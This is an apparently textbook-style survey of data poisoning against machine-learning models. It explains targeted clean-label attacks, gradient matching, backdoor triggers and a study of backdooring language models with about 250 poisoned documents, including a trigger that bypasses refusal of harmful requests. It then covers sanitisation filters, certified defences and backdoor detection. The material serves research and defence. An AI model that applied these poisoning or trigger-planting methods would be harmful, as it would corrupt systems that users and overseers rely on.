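The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier on the features φ(x) that the earlier layers compute from an input x. It gives class i the score wᵢ·φ(x) + bᵢ, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space, even if it is curved in pixel space.

Some users freeze the earlier layers of a pretrained network and train only the last one. The analysis of linear classifiers then applies directly, with φ(x) in place of x. If all the layers train, a poison point changes w, b and φ together, so both the boundary and the points move in feature space.

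### Two ways to fit a poison point

In a simple example, a network's earlier layer computes a single feature, φ = x₁ + 20x₂, and its last layer multiplies that feature by w = 1, with b fixed at zero. In the clean data x₂ is close to zero, so the large weight on it does no harm. A positive target at (1, 0) scores 1, and a negative training point at (−1, 0) scores −1. The attacker moves the negative point to (−1, 0.1). This small change moves the point's feature from −1 to 1, the same as the target's.

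If the earlier layer is frozen, one hinge-loss step of size 0.1 on the poison point lowers w to 0.9. Both points' scores fall to 0.9, and no later step can separate them because the last layer receives the same input for both.

If both layers train, the same step also changes the earlier layer's weights from (1, 20) to (1.1, 19.99). The poison point's score falls to 0.81, but the target's falls only to 0.99. The network can fit the poison point without misclassifying the target. For example, with earlier-layer weights of (1, 0), it would classify the poison point correctly and leave the target's score at 1.

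For any earlier layer of the form φ(x) = Vx, a step on a poison point that violates the margin changes the target's score by approximately

η·y_p·(φ(x_p)·φ(x_t) + 1 + ‖w‖²·x_p·x_t)

The first two terms are the same as for a linear classifier, where similarity in feature space determines how strongly the poison affects the target. The third term comes from the earlier layer and depends on similarity in input space. The example has no bias update, and its remaining terms are 1 and −1, so they cancel. Deeper networks have another term for each additional layer that is trained.

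### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used the same idea on photographs. The attacker picks a target image x_t and a base image x_b from the class that the target should end up in, then searches for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

The first term pulls the image's features towards the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image's, so a person would still give it the base image's label. An attacker who leaves such an image on the web doesn't need to control how it is labelled.

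If training fits the poison point, the target usually crosses the boundary with it. Two points a distance d apart in feature space have scores that differ by at most ‖w‖·d. So if the poison point ends up more than d inside its label's region, the target must be in that region too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog-and-fish task that Koh and Liang had attacked, training only the last layer of a pretrained Inception network. They added one poison image to 1,800 clean ones and repeated the experiment for 1,099 targets. All of the attacks succeeded, compared with 57% of Koh and Liang's attacks that altered a single image. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, while average test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average.

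This case favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. The attacker also knew the exact feature extractor, though not the training images. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible.

### When the earlier layers train too

In a second experiment, Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a pretrained, scaled-down AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10. An attack using a single poison frog that collided with a target airplane in feature space failed. Retraining moved the poison's features back among the other frogs and left the airplane's where they were, much as in the small example above.

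An attacker can make the poison and the target harder to separate by blending a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it. In the small example, a blend of 30% target and 70% base is (−0.4, 0), and moving it to (−0.4, 0.07) gives it the target's feature value of 1. One step on this poison point with both layers training lowers the target's score to 0.94, compared with 0.99 without blending. The blended input is more similar to the target, so fitting the poison through the earlier layer cancels less of the last layer's effect.

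With 50 such images, made from different base images, the attack caused about 60% of target birds to be classified as dogs. It caused 53% of randomly chosen target airplanes to be classified as frogs, and 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified least confidently. Training turned the last layer's boundary by only fractions of a degree, and instead moved the target's features into the base class, as in the poisoned tables of TabICLv2.

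### Surrounding the target

Inputs that collide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can't rely on a collision. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) instead places several poison points around the target.

Suppose the target's features are at (0, 0), and two poison points labelled negative are at (−2, 1) and (2, −1). The target is their midpoint, so any linear classifier gives it the average of their scores. If both poison points are classified as negative, the target is too, even though each poison point is 2.24 units from the target. Poison points at (−0.3, 0.1) and (−0.3, −0.1) are much closer to the target but don't guarantee that it is classified as negative, because a boundary at x₁ = −0.15 separates both points from it.

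Zhu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier that assigns all the poison points to one class is guaranteed to assign the target to that class too if and only if the target's features are a weighted average of the poison points' features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Otherwise, the target lies outside the region that the poison points enclose, and some hyperplane separates it from them. In practice, the attack only brings this region close to the target, because five poison points span at most four dimensions of a much larger feature space.

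In one test on networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, the victim trained a new last layer on 500 images, five of them poisoned ships. The attacker wanted a particular frog classified as a ship, and designed the poisons using 18 substitute networks of six types. Feature collision never succeeded for more than half of the frogs. Surrounding the frog with poisons in feature space succeeded for about half or more on most victim networks, including types that the attacker hadn't used.

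When the victim fine-tuned all layers, the success rate dropped almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target at several depths of the network at once. This raised the rate above 60% for victims of the same types as the substitutes, but the attack still rarely transferred to GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the substitutes' designs. All these results come from one pair of classes.

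### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, dropped the aim of placing poison near the target in feature space. If an attacker could add the target itself with the wrong label, each training step on it would lower the loss for that label. The attacker can't do this without being obvious, but can alter correctly labelled images until their gradient points in nearly the same direction. If g_t is the gradient of the mislabelled target and g_p the total gradient of the poison, the attack minimises

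1 − (g_t·g_p)/(‖g_t‖·‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. To a first approximation, a step along −g_p lowers the loss for the wrong label whenever the cosine is positive. In the small two-layer example, the colliding poison point has a cosine of 0, so fitting it barely affects the target. The blended one has a cosine of 0.39.

The gradients cover all layers, so the method accounts for changes in φ. But the attacker computes them on a single trained network, and the victim's network passes through many other parameter values during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack works if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough. They don't prove that alignment on one network carries over to the rest of training, but they measure the alignment in one poisoned network and find that it stays positive.

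The main test used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Averaged over ten targets, each tested on eight newly trained networks, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases and feature collision in 1.25%. Feature collision succeeded in 52.5% of cases on a six-layer network with larger pixel changes.

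Ordinary training practice can still disrupt the attack. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped the images during training, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%, but an attacker who simulated these changes while making the poison raised it to 91%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases with 0.05% of the images altered. It was weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, whose model the attacker couldn't inspect. There, the wrong class ranked first in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

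### The same attacks under common conditions

These image attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and their success rates come from very different experiments. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced the original conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), where feature collision succeeded in 92% of cases and surrounding the target in 88%. With a standard optimiser and random crops and flips, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Mirroring the target image without changing the poison reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%. Some of the supposedly inconspicuous images were visibly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.

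They then compared the attacks on a common benchmark that limited pixel changes to 8 levels and used 100 random targets for each CIFAR-10 result. They poisoned one per cent of the training images, which meant 25 of 2,500 when the features were frozen and 500 of 50,000 when the network was trained from scratch. The frozen features came from a network trained on a separate data set.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Frozen features, known network | Frozen features, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
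|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Surrounding the target | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Bullseye Polytope is a later version of the surrounding attack that tries to keep the target at the centre of the poison points. Its success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% when the victim uses a different network, which shows how much the attack depends on knowing φ. Training from scratch defeats most attacks that work by placing features, but not on every data set. When the victim trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs with more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of cases and gradient matching in 32%.

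On the same CIFAR-10 benchmark, Geiping and colleagues report that gradient matching succeeds 30% of the time with one substitute network and 41% with six networks of mixed types. The attack is therefore a threat to networks trained from scratch, but under tighter limits it succeeds less often than the 90% in their main test. Average rates also hide large differences between easy and hard targets, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues objected in 2025.

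### A backdoor as a displacement

The attacks above have to move one chosen input across the boundary, whereas a backdoor uses a pattern that can move many inputs across it. In the toy spam filter, the trigger had its own feature with a weight of −10. An image network has no such feature at the start, but training can adjust the earlier layers until they respond to the pattern.

If adding the trigger to an input changes its features from φ(x) to φ(x) + d, its score changes by w·d. Suppose clean positive inputs lie between 1 and 4 units from the boundary, and the trigger moves their features 6 units towards the negative side. They all end up between 2 and 5 units inside the negative region. A displacement of 2 units would move only the inputs less than 2 units from the boundary across it, so the attack would succeed only some of the time. With several classes, the displacement has to raise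 the target class's score relative to the true class's score by more than the true class's original lead.

In a real network, the displacement d varies from input to input because the layers are not linear. The attack works if d is large enough for most inputs.

As in the spam filter, testing on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor, because poisoning can leave the features of inputs without the trigger, and the boundary near them, almost unchanged. Using more clean test images would give a more precise estimate of accuracy but wouldn't make the backdoor easier to detect.

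The attacker can also hide the trigger from anyone who inspects the training data. The hidden-trigger attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested does this through feature collision. Each poison image looks like an ordinary member of its class, but its features match those of an image patched with the trigger. The attack succeeded in 69% of cases under the original conditions. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, it succeeded in only 10% when the features were frozen and known to the attacker, and in 2.7% when the network was trained from scratch. Another backdoor attack with correct labels fell from 86% to 1% with training from scratch. So a backdoor is much harder to plant when the labels have to look right and the pixels can hardly change.

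### The survey's expectations for networks

Miller and colleagues expected deep networks to be less fragile than support vector machines under indiscriminate poisoning, because a support vector machine's boundary depends explicitly on a few training points. But they found deep networks "quite vulnerable" to backdoors. They also suggested that few researchers had studied indiscriminate poisoning of deep networks because it would require very heavy computation. For example, poisoning 10% of a million training points means choosing 100,000 positions and labels.

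A later paper, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds. It makes the computation more manageable by training a model to generate tens of thousands of poison points together, instead of optimising them one by one, and reports that the resulting attacks are effective against networks. This shows that such attacks are feasible, but not that they work with as little poison as attacks on support vector machines.

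The comparison with support vector machines was also less favourable to networks than it looked, because the survey's example of one highly damaging point came from the best of several restarts. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison did only slightly less damage to a network with ten hidden units than to linear classifiers. That agrees with the survey's expectation, but a result from such a small network is weak evidence about large ones.

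A network's flexibility may help the defender against indiscriminate poisoning but help the attacker in a backdoor attack. To fit a mislabelled point, a linear classifier has to change its scores over the whole space, while a large network can make a more local change that does less damage elsewhere. But the network can also learn a separate response to a trigger without losing accuracy on clean data.

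### A near-constant number of documents

The strongest evidence for the survey's warning about backdoors comes from language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned samples to backdoor a larger model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training data included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

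Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is improbable, and they found that an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

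With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model.

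The toy spam filter suggests why the number of poisoned points needed might not grow with the training set. The trigger feature x₃ is zero in all clean mail, so clean emails never change its weight. If training takes one hinge-loss step of size 0.1 per email, each poisoned email with the trigger and a "legitimate" label lowers that weight by 0.1. The spam at (3, 1) has a score of 4, so with the trigger added it gets through once the weight falls below −4. If clean mail keeps the other weights in place, this takes 41 poisoned emails, whether the filter trains on a thousand clean emails or a million. In the nearest-mean classifier, the number grew with the training set because every clean point helped set the mean that the poison had to move.

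A language model has no separate weight for a trigger phrase, so this is only an analogy, but some of the study's other results fit it. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even as the poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. When each training step included more poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the backdoor requires a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

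In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned samples worked. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results.

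Ordinary tests did not reveal these backdoors either. A backdoored Pythia model's accuracy differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point on eight standard language benchmarks. Immediately after poisoning, some similar but incorrect triggers also caused the switch to German. Further training on clean text largely removed these false activations, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

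"Near-constant" describes only the range tested. The study used only three document counts, which place the smallest sufficient number between 100 and 250, so the number could grow with model size within that range without being detected. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents.

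It is also unclear whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive until the model reaches users. Further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the study's appendix reports that its pretraining attacks did not survive later fine-tuning. Those tests used relatively small models and a simple form of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors persisted through more elaborate training, especially in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted in pretraining.

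The result doesn't contradict the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which is that the number of poison points the best defence can tolerate grows with the size of the training set. These models had no defence against poisoning, and the conjecture doesn't cover how few points an attack on an undefended model needs.

### Where the boundary is no longer literal

Decision boundaries still describe how a language model predicts a single token. The last layer of a typical model gives each token in the vocabulary a linear score based on the features of the preceding text, and the boundary between two tokens is the flat surface where their scores are equal. A trigger changes the features and therefore the scores.

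The model in these tests draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring token. Poisoning can therefore change the output without moving the features across any boundary. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next draw and changes the features again, and this happens hundreds of times in a generated passage.

The last layer also has no "gibberish" class. The poisoned documents contain random tokens, so a model fits them best by spreading probability over much of the vocabulary. The trigger therefore moves the features towards where many tokens have similar scores, instead of deep into the region of one token. The researchers chose the perplexity threshold of 50 after judging the quality of the text.

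Although refusing or complying with a harmful request looks more like a two-class problem, a separate model assigns the classes by grading the finished answer. The boundary between refusal and compliance is therefore the grader's decision boundary, and the poisoned model only has boundaries between possible next tokens.

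## Defences that limit how far the boundary moves

A defender can restrict where poison points may lie, which updates the classifier accepts, or how much each point can move the boundary. A defender can also leave the poison in place and prove that a limited amount of it can't change a prediction. These defences usually reduce accuracy on clean data, and several of them need data that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

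### Filters on position

Sanitisation removes suspicious points before training. The distance-to-centre filter, or sphere filter, keeps a point x with label y only if it lies within a radius r of the mean of its class:

‖x − m_y‖ ≤ r

In the nearest-mean example, the clean points lie within 0.8 of their class means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A filter with r = 1 around those means removes negative-labelled poison at (6, 0) and (−2, 6), which are 8 and 6 units from the negative mean.

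This filter is weaker when there are many features. If each of 100 features has variance 1 within a class, clean points typically lie about √100 = 10 from their mean. The radius then has to be more than 10 to keep most of them, so a poison point 8 units from its class mean, straight towards the other class, passes the filter. The slab filter catches this point because it measures distance only along the line joining the two means, where clean points rarely lie more than 3 units from their mean. But it ignores displacement at right angles to that line, so it would miss the poison at (−2, 6).

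A nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their k-th nearest neighbour. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* uses k = 5. Each of four poison points at (6, 0) has only three neighbours at distance zero, and its fifth-nearest neighbour is a clean positive at least 3.2 units away, so the filter can remove it. If there are six poison points, each one's fifth-nearest neighbour is another poison point at distance zero. No point in the training set can have a smaller distance, so the filter keeps all six, and they still flip the target.

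Some defenders relabel training points instead of removing them, giving each point the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This fails when many of those neighbours are also poison, as Li, Miller and colleagues (2021) point out in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*. In the earlier attack with eleven mislabelled points at (2, 0), each poison point's ten nearest neighbours are the other poison points, so its label stays wrong.

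### The worst case behind a filter

Filters reduce the room for poison, which is one of the three factors that make a data set vulnerable, along with separation and spread. Suya and colleagues note that filters shrink the set of permitted poison points, which can lower Steinhardt and colleagues' min-max bound on the average hinge loss. That bound also limits the error rate, because every error has a hinge loss of at least 1.

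Steinhardt and colleagues combined the sphere and slab filters and trained support vector machines on the remaining data. Both filters measure distances from class means, although the survey by Miller and colleagues calls this a nearest-neighbour defence. Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed an ideal defender who knows the true class means, then a realistic one who must calculate them from the poisoned data. The table gives test errors under the strongest attacks they tried.

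| Data set | Class means | Poisoning rate | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | true | up to 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | true | up to 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |

With the true means, the bound guarantees an error of at most 7% on the digits and 10% on Dogfish, even against untried attacks. The guarantee depends on the two assumptions mentioned earlier. The assumption that clean outliers hardly affect the classifier is a strong one when the filter removes about 30% of the data, because some points far from their class mean may be close to the boundary.

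The film reviews are much easier to attack because they have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the classes. Irrelevant features give the attacker more places to put poisoned points but don't increase the distance between the classes.

When the defender calculates the means from poisoned data, the attacker can move the filter as well as the boundary. In the attack on the digits, almost all the poison lies at one position. It shifts the mean of its class and turns the line between the means, as the five points at (−2, 6) did in the nearest-mean example. The slab turns with that line, so the poison can lie far beyond the other class's mean without being removed. This takes a lot of poison, and at rates up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the digits as safe, with an average training loss of at most 0.12.

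A defender can keep poisoned points from distorting the filter by building it from trusted data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) does this for models that keep learning as new data arrives, using a clean starting set that the attacker can't change.

### Attackers who know the filter

A filter that stops existing attacks may not stop one designed with that filter in mind. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* tested five filters: sphere, slab, nearest-neighbour, one that discards points with high training loss, and one that discards points outside the main directions of variation. The filters stopped every existing attack it tried. But at a poisoning rate of 3%, attacks designed to evade the filters raised a support vector machine's error from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Flipping labels alone did much less damage.

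The attacker needed a fairly accurate idea of the defender's training procedure to get past the loss filter. This filter significantly reduced the damage when the defender trained with a different loss function or optimiser than the attacker expected, but the other four filters did not.

Miller and colleagues object to how the 2018 paper evaluated its attacks. The attacker chose the poison to maximise the loss on a test set, and the paper then measured the damage on the same set. Miller and colleagues call this "highly biased" and suggest that the attacker should choose the poison using a substitute, such as the clean training data.

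The 2018 paper had already defended this choice by arguing that a defender should be prepared for an attacker who knows the test inputs, and that some attackers choose those inputs themselves. For example, someone might want a fake-news classifier to accept every page from a particular website. This is a good argument for using the method to study targeted attacks, but the experiments measured average error on ordinary inputs, which an attacker wouldn't normally know in advance.

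The bias can be large, as it was when Suya and colleagues attacked Dogfish and the poison overfitted to the test images. However, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error on film reviews to 23% with an algorithm that takes no test data as input. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the test set to get past these filters, though the errors of 24% and 29% may overstate what an attacker could achieve without it.

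### Testing updates on trusted data

A defender can test how a new point affects the classifier, rather than whether the point looks unusual. Miller and colleagues describe a defence for spam filters that adds a new email or a small batch of emails to the training set, retrains, and rejects the addition if accuracy on a validation set falls. This requires a clean validation set and an initial training set collected before any poisoning.

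The test restricts an indiscriminate attacker more than a targeted one. In the nearest-mean example, the four poison points that flip the target cause no errors on clean points, so a defender with a similar validation set would accept all four. Backdoors pass for the same reason, unless the validation set contains the trigger. A patient attacker can also keep each update's effect too small to measure, although the share of traffic they control limits how far the boundary moves in total.

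If the poison is embedded in the original training set, the defender has no clean classifier for comparison and doesn't know which points to test. Removing points one at a time may not help. In the maximum-margin example with two negative-labelled poison points at 0.5, removing either one leaves the boundary at 0.75, and only removing both returns it to 0. If 30 of 1,000 training points are poison, there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ sets of 30 to test, and the defender doesn't know how many points are poison. Miller and colleagues therefore consider the method impractical for embedded poison. They also warn that an attacker may poison the validation set.

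### Separating poison into its own component

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) takes a different approach to embedded poison. A naive Bayes spam filter is vulnerable because it describes all spam, including any poison, with a single set of word frequencies. The defence allows two components for spam, each with its own word frequencies, and starts the second one close to legitimate mail so that it absorbs the poison. The filter then discards the component whose messages mostly look legitimate.

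The experiments used about 16,000 training emails and added up to 100,000 attack emails. When the filters started with clean data and the poison arrived later, the defended filter's accuracy stayed around 90%, while the ordinary filter's dropped rapidly beyond 20,000 attack emails. With embedded poison, the defence was much better than the ordinary filter against strong attacks and about the same against weak ones. These are very large attacks, since even 20,000 attack emails outnumber the clean ones. The defence also assumes that only the spam class contains poison.

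Li and colleagues removed that restriction. They fit a mixture of clusters to each class and choose between possible explanations of the data with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = (number of parameters) × ½ ln N − log-likelihood

where N is the number of training points and lower values are better. If a cluster's points fit another class better than the class on their label, moving them there improves the log-likelihood, and removing the cluster also saves parameters. The method removes the points it has moved to another class before training the classifier.

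Suppose each class has ten clean points on a line, and an attacker adds eleven poison points that are labelled negative but distributed like the clean positives. A separate Gaussian component for the poison needs a mean, a variance and a weight, and these three parameters add 3 × ½ ln 31 ≈ 5.2 to the BIC. The positive component fits the poison about equally well, so removing the extra component lowers the BIC, and the defence identifies the poison.

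The method would keep a compact cluster of negative-labelled points around 6. If the positive component has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, each of these points is 8 standard deviations from that mean. Moving a point to that component would lower the log-likelihood by about 8²/2 = 32, far more than the 5.2 gained by removing the cluster. The method is therefore suited to mislabelled points that are typical of another class, and a distance filter to distant ones.

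Li and colleagues report that their defence worked against strong attacks on several types of classifier and did better than earlier defences. But they assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, so their results don't show how well it would work against poison designed to evade it.

### Limiting each point's pull

In the earlier example with ten clean points at 1 and −1, one negative-labelled poison point at 11 reverses a classifier trained with the hinge loss. A bounded loss prevents this. If no point's loss can exceed 2, the original classifier with w = 1 has a total loss of 2, all from the poison, while the reversed classifier has a total loss of 10.9. Minimising the total loss therefore keeps w at 1 or more. The attacker now needs six distant poison points, instead of one, to reverse the classifier.

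A bounded loss isn't convex, so training may stop at a poor local minimum. Finding the best classifier can be about as hard as minimising the number of training errors.

An easier defence is to clip gradients, which limits the length of each one. In the earlier two-step example, a poison point at (2, 1) lowers the target's score by 0.3 per step, and one at (6, 3) lowers it by 0.7. If the defender limits every gradient to length 1, they lower it by 0.12 and 0.10, so moving the poison outwards no longer helps the attacker. Some training methods designed for privacy clip gradients and also add random noise. Li and colleagues found that this kind of defence became much less effective as the attacker added more poison, because it reduces each point's effect but not the number of points.

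For support vector machines, Miller and colleagues discuss a method that adjusts the training objective to account for the probability that labels are wrong. The method improves robustness, but reducing C gives similar benefits, and a defender usually doesn't know that probability. Assuming a high probability as a precaution lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

Other methods identify harmful points by their gradients during training. Li and colleagues describe one, called SEVER, that puts the gradients of all points in a class into a matrix and finds the direction in which their sum of squares is largest. It removes the points with the largest components in that direction, retrains and repeats. Suppose 20 clean points have gradients of length 1 along the first axis, and two poison points have gradients of length 5 along the second. The sums of squares are 20 and 50, so SEVER picks the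 second direction and removes the poison. If the poison gradients have length 3, their sum of squares is only 18, and SEVER removes clean points instead. But this poison also moves the average gradient less, by 0.27 instead of 0.45.

The defender has to decide in advance what fraction of the data to remove. Li and colleagues also criticise the method's evaluation for reporting how much test error improved but not how many clean points the method removed.

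*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists strong data augmentation, random noise and combinations of models as further ways to make training robust.

### Voting between separate models

A defender can also split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each and classify inputs by majority vote. If a fixed rule assigns each training point to a part using only the point itself, an inserted point enters only one part and can change at most one vote. Suppose 49 models vote 38 to 11 on an input. Inserting 13 points can at worst make the vote 25 to 24, which leaves the result unchanged, but inserting 14 could make it 24 to 25.

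This certificate holds regardless of where the attacker puts the points, how they are labelled, or how the individual models work. Altering an existing point's features can affect two models instead of one, because the point may move from one part to another. The same vote therefore guarantees protection against only six altered points.

However, each model trains on only one forty-ninth of the data. In terms of the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if a model needs n points to classify an input correctly, N training points are enough to train about N/n models, and the vote can still be correct when somewhat fewer than half of them are poisoned.

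If the attacker can only flip labels, the defender can learn features from all the inputs without using labels, then train a small classifier on the labels in each part of the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves the certificate for this case. The ordinary vote count assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's prediction, but many models can withstand more. Suppose five models vote 4 to 1, and the four in the majority would take 3, 5, 8 and 10 flips to change. The attacker has to change two of them, which takes at least 3 + 5 = 8 flips. The prediction is safe against seven flips, whereas the ordinary vote count guarantees safety against only one.

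The table shows their results for strongly regularised models as the number of flips that at least half of the correctly classified test images can withstand.

| Data set | Parts | Certified flips, median |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 |

With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has about 50 labelled images, and flipping one label is often enough to change its prediction. Using fewer parts gives fewer votes but makes each vote harder to change. But with very weak regularisation, more parts improved the certificate.

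### Exact certificates for wide networks

A certificate is exact if it gives the true number of manipulations that a prediction can withstand, not just a lower bound. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) derive an exact certificate for label flips by treating a very wide network as a support vector machine. In the limit of infinite width, training a network on the soft-margin loss is equivalent to training a support vector machine whose kernel is the expected inner product between the network's gradients at two inputs. The expression φ(x_p)·φ(x_t) + 1 + ‖w‖²·x_p·x_t from the two-layer example is an inner product of this kind.

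Training and attack form a nested problem, which Sabanayagam and colleagues rewrite exactly as a mixed-integer program. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, this works for only a few hundred training points, because the program is NP-hard in the worst case.

They make the problem much easier by choosing a very small C. In a support vector machine without a bias, suppose every training point has the weight C. Then

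yᵢsᵢ = C·Σyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ C·Σ|k(xᵢ, xⱼ)|

If C is small enough to keep the right-hand side at or below 1 for every training point, no point lies beyond the margin, and equal weights are a solution whatever the labels are. A target t then has the score C·Σyᵢk(xᵢ, t), so flipping a label changes only the sign of one term.

To find the fewest flips, the attacker starts with the largest terms that support the current prediction. If the terms are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2, their sum is 9. Flipping one of the 3s reduces it to 3, and flipping the other reduces it to −3. The attacker therefore needs two flips to change the prediction, so the exact certificate is one flip. With more than two classes the calculation is more complicated, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues can still find the exact certificate for a single model in polynomial time.

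With this method, a single model on CIFAR-10 could certify some test images against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. In an earlier evaluation, voting certified none against more than 500. In several comparisons, a single model also had much higher certified accuracy (the share of test inputs both correctly classified and certified) than a vote between models of the same type. So splitting the data can reduce robustness when the underlying model is already robust.

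The certified CIFAR-10 model has one infinitely wide hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it computes a linear function of features from a separate pretrained network. The certificate covers only labels, so the defender has to trust those features. A small C can also reduce accuracy on clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy remains competitive.

With high probability, a real network's output differs from the support vector machine's by an amount of order ln(m)/√m, where m is the width of the network's narrowest layer. Ignoring constants, this is 0.092 for a width of 10,000 and 0.014 for a million, so the approximation improves slowly with width. A method from 2025 certifies finite networks directly by bounding how far their parameters can move, but its bounds quickly become too loose to be useful, especially with many classes.

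### Finding backdoors in feature space

A backdoor trigger shifts an input's features, so poisoned training images may form a separate group within the class they are labelled as. Miller and colleagues describe one defence that divides each class's features into two clusters and checks whether one consists of poisoned images. Another projects the features onto the direction in which they vary most and removes the outliers.

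The second method can fail when there is little poison. If a share p of the points labelled as one class is poison, and the poison's mean is a distance d from the clean mean, the variance along the line between the two means rises by about p(1 − p)d². Suppose the clean features have variance 1 along that line and 2 in the direction where they vary most. With d = 6 and p = 5%, the poison raises the first variance to 2.71, so the method examines the direction that separates poison from clean points. With p = 1%, the variance rises only to 1.36, and the method examines the wrong direction. The defender also has to guess how many points to remove. The evaluation that Miller and colleagues discuss doesn't report how many clean images the method discarded.

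Defenders without the training set can look for the trigger in the finished network. For every pair of classes, they search for the smallest change that moves most images from one class to the other. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor, because the boundary is unusually close in that direction. Defenders can also check inputs as they arrive by blending each one separately with several clean images. If the prediction hardly varies, a trigger is probably determining it. Miller and colleagues report that this method works well with a clearly visible trigger, but say it is unclear how well it works with fainter ones.

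### Strength against detectability

The clustering example supports the survey's claim that a stronger attack may be easier to detect. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this for evasion at test time. As the changes to CIFAR-10 images grow, the classifier misclassifies more images, but a detector also catches more, so the share that both fool the classifier and escape detection peaks at about 13%. For poisoning, they only suggest a similar effect may occur, for instance when more backdoored images form a more distinct cluster.

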